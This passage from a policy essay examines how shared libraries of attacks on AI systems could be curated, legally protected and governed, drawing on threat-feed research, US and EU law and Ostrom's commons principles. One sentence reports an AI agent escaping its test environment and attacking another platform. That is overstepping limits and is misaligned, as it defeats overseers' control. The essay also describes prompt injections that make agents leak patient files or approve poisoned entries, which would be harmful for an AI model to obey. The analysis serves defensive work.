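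The blocklist drifted away from the pandemic in this way. Before the automatic check, the list was much shorter, and up to 73% of its domains had COVID-19 keywords in their names. Afterwards, only 1.4% to 3.6% did, and more domains contained the word "whatsapp" than all the COVID-19 keywords combined. The true share of pandemic-related domains was probably somewhat higher, because some pandemic scams are hosted under unrelated names.

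A lower threshold would have let in more pandemic scams, but also more mistakes. In a separate database, the researchers found 610 domains with COVID-19 keywords that met the coalition's threshold and 5,767 that had between 4 and 10 votes. In a sample of 250 domains from a COVID-19 list published by the company DomainTools, 6% were visibly pandemic-related abuse, compared with 2% for the coalition. But 13% of the DomainTools sample was legitimate, including the site of a Wuhan company that sold welding equipment.

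Bouwman and colleagues tested whether the coalition's list was useful by checking whether anyone had already acted against each domain when it was listed. For 58.4% of all listed domains, the organizations that register domain names had already disabled the domain or Google was already warning browser users about it. For domains with COVID-19 keywords, the figure was only 25.1%. The list was therefore most useful for COVID-19 domains, which it had mostly stopped covering.

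Nearly all the remaining domains had votes from ten or more scanners, so even these were usually known to the industry. But what one company knows may not reach another company's customers. Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains, at one point blocked only 30% of the domains on the list. After it began using the list in May 2020, it blocked almost all of them.

Bouwman and colleagues draw three lessons:

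- **More members don't automatically mean more shared information.** A crowd of strangers may even have discouraged some members from sharing sensitive material, or material that they feared other firms would exploit commercially.
- **An open group needs a quality check that can handle the volume.** The coalition had one, but it threw out much of what members could have added. In June the organizers introduced a bot that let members vet one another's submissions, by which time most had stopped taking part.
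- **Existing defenses adapt quickly to new kinds of threat.** When Google's browser warnings covered a listed domain, they had got there first 96% of the time.

Operators of an AI attack library can apply the first two lessons almost directly. The third may be less reliable for prompt injection, because ready-made filters have done badly on unfamiliar attacks.

### How little threat feeds overlap

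A check that requires many sources to agree makes sense only if good sources usually see the same things. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) found little overlap between the threat feeds of two leading commercial vendors, in a part of the market where a subscription costs about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% of the file fingerprints, 2.8% of the internet addresses and 4.0% of the domains appeared in both feeds.

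The researchers also compared all the indicators the vendors published over five months. The second vendor had 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first had 1.3% of the second's. Only 44 indicators appeared in both feeds, and on average one vendor listed them more than a month after the other. Less than 1% of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of four large free feeds. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), which measured a broader range of public and commercial feeds, also found significant limitations in using those feeds for their stated purposes.

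Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough idea of what the vendors missed. If both had drawn independently from one pool of malicious indicators, the second vendor would have found about 13% of the pool and the first about 1.3%. Together they would have found

1 − (1 − 0.13)(1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%.

The real figure is probably higher because the vendors have different customers and so don't draw from the same pool. But either explanation suggests that combining sources adds a lot of new material.

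In interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, the researchers found that buyers cared more about saving their analysts' time than about missed threats, and preferred small, well-chosen feeds. A library that adds every attack it receives could therefore cover more attacks than a selective one but be less useful to a hospital with one security analyst.

### Confirming an attack on a changing model

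The curator of an AI attack library can often test a reported attack by running it on the target model, whereas the coalition's organizers relied on other companies' scanners. The curator can therefore accept a new attack that works, even if no existing filter recognizes it.

The difficulty is that a model can answer the same text differently each time. Suppose a member reports an attack that succeeds in 2% of attempts. A curator who tries it 10 times will see nothing but failures 82% of the time, and may reject a true report. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the curator needs *n* tries, where

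1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives *n* = 149. For an attack that works half the time, 5 tries are enough.

If the automatic judge sometimes reports false successes, more tries make a worthless attack more likely to appear to work. With a judge that wrongly reports success in 2% of attempts, such an attack has a 95% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 149 tries. A person therefore has to read the apparent successes before the curator accepts the entry.

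A test can also fail because the developer updated the model after the contributor reported the attack, so a failed test doesn't prove that the report was wrong. With an open-weight model, the curator can keep a copy of the exact version and repeat the test years later. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the old version may no longer be available. A log of the original attack may then be the best evidence left, though a dishonest contributor could fabricate one.

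It helps to record separately whether an attack worked when it was reported and whether it works now. For example, an attack might succeed in 6 of 200 tries in May and none of 200 in September. If the true success rate were still 3%, 200 straight failures would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so something has almost certainly changed. But the September result is still consistent with a success rate of about 1%, which is enough for an attacker who can retry hundreds of times.

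Reports of real incidents are harder to confirm. The curator usually can't run an attack on a hospital's own agent, with its particular tools and patient records. The curator could build a similar agent with invented records, but if the attack fails there, it may be only because the two agents differ. In such cases the curator could publish the report with a lower evidence grade, on a scale like the one in MITRE ATLAS.

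### Duplicates and false confirmation

Duplicate entries waste readers' time and can mislead them. If five members copy the same jailbreak from a forum and submit it, five organizations can appear to have discovered or suffered the attack independently. A curator can avoid this by keeping one entry per attack and adding each sighting to it, with a date and the source of the text.

A similar problem may have affected the coalition's automatic check. In mid-May 2020, one of VirusTotal's scanners suddenly began recognizing far more of the listed domains. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that it may have started copying the coalition's list. If so, its votes were no longer independent evidence for the check. The same could happen to a library of attacks on AI systems if filter vendors train on it and its curator then uses their filters to judge new entries.

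### Deliberately false submissions

An attacker who can contribute to a library can try to damage the defenses built from it. The simplest way is to submit ordinary text labeled as an attack, so that filters trained on it block legitimate requests. If the text contains a phrase that appears in one of every thousand normal requests, a service with a million requests a day could block about 1,000 more of them a day. The coalition's false alarms, though apparently honest mistakes, show how such errors affect outsiders. Owners of wrongly listed domains had to join the Slack workspace and ask for the domains to be removed.

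A saboteur could also submit real attacks labeled as harmless, so that filters learn to let them through. Even correct entries can do damage. Tehabsim and colleagues found that genuine attacks in a detector's reference set made it worse at detecting others. Someone who knew how a detector worked might be able to choose real attacks that would weaken it, and checking that each attack works would not stop them.

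Other submissions could target the library itself. If a curator uses an AI agent to sort new entries, the agent will read many prompt injections, and one may include an instruction to approve everything from a certain contributor. A submitted attack generator could also contain ordinary malware. The curator should therefore run submissions on an isolated computer and use an agent that can label entries but not publish them.

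Members' reviews of one another's submissions help only if several people check each entry. The coalition's bot asked a single member for a verdict, and Bouwman and colleagues warn that this member could be unqualified or hostile. Suppose 5% of reviewers are hostile and the curator assigns reviewers at random. A false entry that needs one approval reaches a hostile reviewer 5% of the time. If it needs two, both reviewers are hostile only about 0.25% of the time. This protection disappears if one attacker can open a hundred accounts, which is easy in a group that doesn't check identities.

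### Candor and outside scrutiny

A contributor whose own system failed has the most to lose from a leak, and removing its name from the report may not protect it. Suppose a group has 50 members, one in ten uses a particular vendor's agent, and one in five has connected its agent to a scheduling system. If these two traits are unrelated, only about one member has both, so a report that mentions both practically identifies the contributor. But readers need the same details to judge whether the attack could work on their own systems.

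An ISAC can partly solve this by having its staff learn who sent a report, question the sender and remove identifying details before passing it on. Members then need to trust one another less but the staff more, and the staff may have interests of their own. Nelson says FS-ISAC gets its money from member firms, sponsors and partners, and a member might reasonably wonder how it would handle a report that embarrassed a sponsor. The planned AI-ISAC would face the same question if AI developers paid for it.

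Even sensible rules can look unfair to members who don't know the reasons for them. The coalition's organizers accepted domains with fewer than 10 votes if they came from a few trusted companies, because the organizers knew those companies' data was good. An unknown volunteer with an equally good domain had to meet the full threshold. If a library does the same, it should publish the rule and let contributors appeal.

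An open library covers more attacks, because different sources see different ones, and gets more scrutiny, because outsiders can find errors that members missed. Members of a closed library can be candid more easily, because they know who will read what they write. The evidence on candor is limited, since the Swiss survey had no open group for comparison and Bouwman and colleagues only suspect that strangers discouraged sharing in the coalition. But the reasoning is plausible, and a hospital's lawyers would probably see a great difference between telling a few vetted colleagues about a leak and telling 4,000 people whose names nobody has checked.

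## Legal protection and institutions for sharing AI attack data

A hospital that tells other organizations how its AI agent leaked patient files creates a record that patients' lawyers, regulators and journalists would want to see. The main US law that reduces the risk of sharing such records is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote it with ordinary computer networks in mind, so it protects some reports of attacks on AI systems much better than others.

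### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even where another law would forbid it. Companies that follow its rules get three kinds of protection:

- Nobody can successfully sue them for sharing or receiving the indicators.
- Competitors can exchange indicators without violating antitrust law, although they still can't use the exchange to fix prices or divide up customers.
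- Indicators given to the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use them to take action against a company's lawful activities.

The Act protects the hospital for sharing information about the attack, but patients could still sue it over the leak. In the earlier example of a group with 50 members, a report of a real attack cost $10,000 to prepare and another $20,000 in expected bad publicity. A 1% chance of a $500,000 lawsuit over the report would add $5,000 to the expected cost. The Act would remove that $5,000 but not the other $30,000.

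A company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must obey lawful limits that the sender sets, which gives a Traffic Light Protocol label some legal weight. Both must also protect the indicators from unauthorized access. A members' group can easily do this, but a company that posts an attack string on a public website would have trouble arguing that it had. The Act therefore seems to favor closed libraries over open ones.

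### Prompt injections, jailbreaks and records of misuse

Under the Act, a cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The threat must involve an unauthorized effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. Conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" doesn't count as a threat. No court appears to have decided how these definitions apply to attacks on AI systems.

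An injection that makes the hospital's agent send out patient files fits the definition easily, because the planted text is a method of exploiting a vulnerability to get confidential data. The hospital could share the text, the place where the attacker hid it and the address that received the files. It would have to remove the patients' names, which aren't needed to recognize the attack. An injection that a tester found in a simulation probably fits too, because the definition includes vulnerabilities that no attacker has used yet.

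Jailbreaks are harder to classify under the Act. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the developer's computers keep working normally and no private data leaks. The training that makes the model refuse protects people outside the system, so it may not be a security control as the Act defines the term. The user may also have done nothing more than violate the consumer terms of service. The developer has a stronger argument that the Act applies if the jailbreak reveals a secret system prompt or gets the model to break into other people's computers.

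A record of a user's misuse might contain the user's messages, the model's answers and the account details. If the user was developing malware, the parts that describe the malware probably fit the 2015 Act's definitions, and the user's identity may fit if it is directly related to the threat. A conversation about committing fraud or making a weapon usually doesn't fit, however dangerous the user is, because the threat is not to a computer system. For material that doesn't fit, the Act doesn't override other laws that restrict when online services may give the government the contents of users' messages. Those laws have exceptions, for example for emergencies.

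Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes a more optimistic view from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on answers collected from another company's model.

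### A law that keeps expiring

The Act's original term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions. One ran to January 30, 2026, according to the think tank FDD (2026). A stopgap funding bill later moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Act lapsed twice during this period, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It was in force on December 5, 2026, six days before it was due to expire.

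Most of the opposition comes from Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who will support a long-term renewal only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the law with the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials. The House version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to include the extension.

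A lapse leaves new sharing unprotected, but companies keep their protection for anything they shared while the Act was in force. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing since the original expiry, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. That is plausible because established groups already have contracts and working habits. The Financial Services ISAC operated for 16 years before the Act existed, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A new group for AI attacks would have to persuade each member's lawyers from scratch, so a lapse would probably hurt it more.

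The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on November 20. Several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and the report lists better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options. Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts also want a long-term renewal of the Act. But the report is mainly about people using AI to attack or defend computers, so its findings support sharing attacks on AI systems only indirectly.

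### From the AI-ISAC to the task force

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) to pass information on AI security threats to all critical infrastructure sectors. It would be the first such center for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was going around the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. The administration doesn't appear to have announced a launch since.

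The US government has set up two other bodies. In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

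The White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse mainly handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Engineers from industry and government confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them, as Gold explains in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The executive order doesn't mention attacks on AI systems, and its plan to distribute patches suits a bug in a hospital's database much better than a prompt injection against the hospital's AI agent.

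The other body, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, is closer to an exchange of AI attack data. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). President Trump announced the task force in October 2026, and it adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120-day clock runs out around February 12, 2027.

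At a meeting in November, Michael said that work was moving ahead on national standards under which AI developers would disclose safety incidents and exchange information about cybersecurity. Members also considered how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) connects these plans to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. AI companies later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. With a reporting system, the government could learn of breakouts sooner, but hospitals would benefit only if the government passed the warnings on.

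CISA has had no visible part in the White House's AI task force, although it runs Automated Indicator Sharing and supports Gold Eagle. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, released on January 14, 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what the agency may do with a report, and which protections apply (CISA, 2025). CISA says about 150 specialists helped shape it in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook can't extend the 2015 Act, so a company that reports a jailbreak still has to work out whether the Act applies.

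| Body or scheme | Position in early December 2026 | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no announced launch | Covered by the plan |
| Gold Eagle | Operating since July 2026 | Not its main purpose |
| Task force's reporting system | In development | Covered, including jailbreaks |
| CISA playbook | Published, voluntary | Covered |
| Existing ISACs | Operating | Covered to varying degrees, alongside other threats |

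A hospital in the United States can report an attack on its AI agent, but mostly through channels built for other threats. Some meetings with the government have also become legally riskier. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for talks between officials and infrastructure operators, omits liability protections that its predecessor offered. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

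### A new center or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis center for information technology companies, opposes creating a separate center for AI threats. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is only one of an attacker's many tools, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing. Existing centers look at all the threats their members face and can tell them which matter most. They also know their sectors and have trusted channels to the government and to one another. Officials who have intelligence about AI threats can already share it through those channels.

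IT-ISAC has a stake in this answer, but its argument is strong for phishing emails written by language models, since a bank can treat them much like other phishing emails. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems themselves, because a single model may run inside products at hospitals, banks and power companies, and the developer who can retrain it may not belong to any of their ISACs. If each sector's ISAC sees one odd failure, none of them may realize that the failures share a cause.

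Supporters of a dedicated center point out that AI security affects every sector. Such a center would also give AI companies one place to brief the government. Andersen warned that if officials design it badly, the industry may build "a separate, parallel group." A small center for model developers, connected to the existing ISACs, would probably provide most of the benefit. Hospitals could keep reporting to people they already trust, who could pass the technical details to the developers.

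### Sharing among AI developers

The leading developers already have a group of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks
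- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

This is a club good with strict entry requirements, because the Forum admits only companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models. Hospitals, small firms that build products on somebody else's model, and researchers who find jailbreaks can't join. None of the six companies that signed in 2025 was a Chinese developer of open-weight models, although attacks often transfer to such models.

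The Forum has described the agreement only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how often members share or how quickly. Longpre and colleagues found little sign of such sharing. Some may happen where researchers can't see it, but companies that have a right to share may still choose not to. The members compete directly, so the 2015 Act's antitrust protection is valuable to them. If a jailbreak falls outside the Act's definitions, they must rely on ordinary antitrust law, which usually allows exchanges of technical safety information, but they can't be certain in advance that a particular exchange is legal.

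### European rules

European law relies more on compulsory reports to authorities. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives these providers two days to make an initial report of such a disruption and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers generally wouldn't have to report a new jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

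The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering attack data. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours, and give more detail within 72 hours. An AI agent sold as software would probably be covered, so its maker might have to report an injection that attackers were using against it. Many services that run entirely on the provider's own computers fall outside the law.

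The main EU rule on voluntary sharing is Article 29 of the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that covers hospitals, energy companies and many other organizations. It requires EU countries to let these organizations exchange information on vulnerabilities, techniques and indicators. A separate law on the resilience of financial firms lets banks do the same within trusted communities. Neither law gives immunity like that in the 2015 Act, and a hospital that shares data on an attack still has to comply with data protection and competition law. Unlike the 2015 Act, these European rules do not expire every few months.

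### Independent researchers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect a researcher who shares a threat indicator, but it does not authorize the testing that produced the indicator. The legal risk of testing depends mostly on whose system the researcher attacks.

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs nobody's permission to access it, though the model's license may limit what they do. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot through their own account usually breaks the terms of use, and the company can close the account. Breaking the terms is probably not a crime by itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to see information on a computer don't violate the main federal hacking law by accessing that information for a forbidden purpose, but it left open how far contracts can limit access.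 The risk is highest when the researcher attacks somebody else's working agent, because a successful injection against a hospital's agent, for example, could expose real patient files.

In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give instructions for a weapon can't be sure it applies. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, partly because the obstacles they described came from companies' control over accounts rather than from those rules.

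In the United States, publishing an attack generally carries less legal risk than testing it on someone else's system, because the First Amendment protects most truthful speech. But researchers can agree to give up that freedom, as participants in some bounty programs do.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want developers to run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbor. Researchers would follow standard rules of conduct and submit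 standard reports, and a coordinating body would send each report to everyone the flaw affects.

An attacker whose account is suspended could falsely claim to be a researcher. A developer can partly guard against this by judging conduct, such as whether the person avoided other users' data and reported the flaw promptly. But during the test, it often can't tell a researcher from a criminal, because both may send identical messages. The 2024 proposal suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and giving suspended users a fair appeal. Vetting makes abuse less likely but could exclude amateurs, who have found many jailbreaks.

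A developer's promise also binds only that developer. If a researcher tests a model through a hospital's agent, the hospital can still sue, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they intend no harm, do no more than necessary and report what they find within short deadlines, but they may not publish without the consent of the national cybersecurity center. That consent may come once a software bug has a patch, but a researcher who reports a prompt injection with no complete fix could wait indefinitely unless the law or the safe harbor sets a publication date.

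## Rules for running a shared library

Laws cover few of the decisions a curator makes every week, such as who may submit an attack, who checks it and when the text becomes public. The best-studied examples of people writing their own rules for a shared resource come from fisheries, forests and irrigation canals.

### The fishers of Alanya

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which people who shared a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, had made and enforced their own rules. She used them to challenge the view that users will ruin such a resource unless it is controlled by the state or divided into private property.

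One of them is the coastal fishery of Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s its roughly 100 fishers fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September the fishers list the usable sites, which are far enough apart that one net doesn't block the next, and draw lots for them. Every boat moves one site east each day until January, then west until May, so everyone gets an equal chance at the migrating fish. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983, and fishers who drew no site mended nets or fished with lines until their turn came.

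The system needs no inspectors because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and will see anyone who has taken it. The others will support that fisher because they want the same protection on their own good days. They have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom argued that government officials could not have designed these rules without spending years on the water mapping the sites.

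Alanya shows only that such a system is possible. The agreement isn't legally binding, about half the fishers didn't belong to the cooperative, and the SES Library reports finding no later study of how the system fared.

### Eight principles and how well they hold up

Ostrom spent weeks looking for specific rules shared by the long-lasting systems and found none, she recalls in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). She then looked for more general regularities and arrived at eight principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested them on 77 cases from other researchers' work, splitting three of the principles in two. The table counts the cases in which a community managed its resource successfully over the long term.

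| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Everyone knows where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. What people get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
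| 4a. Somebody watches the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

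The evidence supports every principle, most strongly the one calling for monitors who answer to the users. But these are correlations in small samples, and many case studies mention only some of the principles. Causation can also run the other way. In one study of Indian forests that Cox and colleagues cite, guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

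### From fish to knowledge

Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg (2014), in *Governing Knowledge Commons*, adapted Ostrom's method because knowledge, unlike fish, has to be produced before anyone can share it. They define a knowledge commons as a community's organized sharing, and sometimes creation, of information. Readers don't use up the information, but producing it takes limited time and money, so the main danger is undersupply.

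Frischmann and colleagues use the Associated Press as an example. Local newspapers could not afford to cover distant events, and rivals could easily copy any story a newspaper paid for. The newspapers set up a cooperative in which each member supplied its own local news and could print everyone else's. A sector's hospitals could similarly share attacks on their AI agents. However, sharing attacks is riskier than sharing news, because some readers may be planning an attack. Frischmann and colleagues tell researchers to look for harm to outsiders, but their examples are mostly about things like cartels.

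In their introduction to *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) list enclosure, pollution and a failure to last as three typical threats to shared knowledge. An attack library would suffer enclosure if a company bought it and closed it to outsiders, pollution if contributors filled it with false entries, and a failure to last if the curator ran out of money.

Hess and Ostrom say that the eight principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and they leave open whether the principles apply to anything as large as a knowledge commons. Five years later, Hess (2012) wrote in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons* that nobody had yet tested the principles of local commons against global ones. Applying the principles to an attack library is therefore reasoning by analogy.

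### Boundaries when attackers can read

Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, carries over worst to a shared attack library. In Alanya, fishers can easily see a stranger setting a net at somebody else's site and chase the boat away, but anyone can copy a public attack string without the curator noticing. Attackers never agreed to any rules, and deleting the entry later doesn't delete their copies. Morrow and Hull, who studied a forestry cooperative in Peru, proposed adding to the principle that users must be able to defend the resource from outsiders, a requirement that a public archive of strings fails completely.

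A curator can still set boundaries within the library. Ostrom and Edella Schlager divided property in shared resources into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these. Someone with a day permit for a state forest, for example, may enter but not cut wood. A library could let everyone read descriptions, let members with confirmed identities download attack strings, and let a smaller group edit entries and admit members. Schlager found that fishers who could enter, harvest and manage were able to organize themselves, and that the right to exclude others helped further, while the right to sell was less important.

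Frischmann and colleagues write that the boundaries of knowledge are "built rather than found". Wikipedia, for instance, puts its boundary around writing, so anyone can read an article but not every edit goes in automatically. This kind of boundary works just as well for an attack library and protects it against false entries. A boundary around reading only slows the spread of an attack string, because a single leak makes the boundary useless. Before publishing a string, the curator therefore has to decide whether it would be acceptable for attackers to have it forever.

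### The other seven principles

The principle of fitting rules to local conditions carries over well to a shared library. Hosted and open-weight models differ so much in who can repair them and how quickly that a single release date would suit very few entries. The principle of keeping benefits in proportion to contributions carries over only to the members' part of a library, where a curator could give contributors more testing or earlier access. In the public part, attackers can take as much as anyone without contributing.

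The principle of participation in rule-making also applies to attack libraries, though it is harder to say who should take part. Ostrom warns that when a local elite makes most of the decisions, the rules tend to benefit that elite. In an attack library, the elite would probably be the large AI developers and security vendors, who can spare staff for committees. The rules also affect small software firms, people who run open-weight models, and patients whose files an agent might leak.

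Members can monitor the quality of entries through their own testing, just as Alanya's fishers catch intruders while at work. When a hospital replays known attacks after an update, software could automatically send the results to the curator. Monitoring what readers do with the entries is much harder. A curator can log downloads and give each member a slightly different wording to trace leaks, but changing even a few characters could stop an attack string found by an optimization program from working.

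Graduated penalties also suit small offenses in a shared library, such as submitting careless reports. Ostrom was surprised to find that first fines were often too low to outweigh the gain from cheating. She came to see them as a way to show offenders that others had noticed and were still willing to trust them. Leaks of working strings need a different approach, because a member who leaks once can give every attacker the whole collection, while a fisher who cheats once gains only a day's catch. The penalty for a deliberate leak should be expulsion the first time.

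A case in MITRE ATLAS shows why a library needs a quick way to settle disputes. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe a weakness in Ray, software that many companies use to run AI workloads. Security scans left it out because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. Attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and computing power. Vendors often make the same argument about prompt injection, so the lesson applies there too. A library could list such a weakness at once and mark it as disputed.

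The right to self-organize matters as much for a library as for a fishery, but the curator doesn't control whether the library has it. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", which helped the Alanya fishers justify their rules. Ostrom notes that where the state doesn't recognize a group, one unhappy member can call in the authorities, so the group can change its rules only if everyone agrees. An American library is in a similar position when the 2015 information-sharing law lapses, or when a nondisclosure agreement lets a developer forbid a researcher from reporting an attack.

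Nesting small groups within larger ones has the weakest support in the table but is already common in threat sharing. In an irrigation system, farmers on one channel may share water by one set of rules while the main branches follow another. Similarly, alongside the public ATLAS catalog, MITRE has run an AI Incident Sharing scheme since September 2024, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymized data on real incidents. A hospital group could keep the sensitive details to itself and send only the technique to the catalog.

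### Who pays and who decides

No two of the following four libraries have the same arrangement. The last column is an inference from what each has published.

| Library | Who pays | Who decides what goes in | If the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and member companies | MITRE's staff | Public copies would remain but go out of date |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | AI labs and the UK AI Security Institute | Gray Swan and its research partners | New rounds would end, and most attacks would stay private |
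| Language Model Security Database | Promptfoo | Promptfoo's reviewer | The site could close, but the papers it summarizes would remain |
| JailbreakBench | Researchers and their institutions | The researchers who maintain it | Copies would remain, but nobody would recheck the attacks |

ATLAS has the most elaborate arrangement. Microsoft and MITRE launched the first version with other contributors in 2020, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE and Microsoft add data-driven generative AI to MITRE ATLAS*. Much of its recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded nonprofit that MITRE operates. The center's participants pay dues and also fund the research projects, according to its *Get Involved* page, and anyone can use the results for free. By Cunningham and Dotter's figures, Secure AI had supplied roughly a quarter of the techniques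 and a third of the case studies in the catalog as of May 2026.

The funders also influence what the Center studies. Executives from its founding members and top-tier partners sit on an advisory council that recommends and evaluates new focus areas (Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Advisory Council*). A small clinic has no seat on the council, although anyone can propose an entry to ATLAS. The editors of MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalog on which ATLAS is modeled, don't promise to accept any proposal, and they give priority to common attacker behavior supported by clear public references. That rule keeps out rumors as well as attacks that only the victim knows about.

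A catalog of descriptions would suffer less from losing its funding than a testing service would. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 26 public copies of the ATLAS data in spring 2026, and any of them could remain available if MITRE's version went offline. But a copy doesn't come with staff to review new attacks. Even well-established catalogs face this risk. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's federal contract to run the CVE list of software vulnerabilities just before it was due to expire.

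### Vendors' influence

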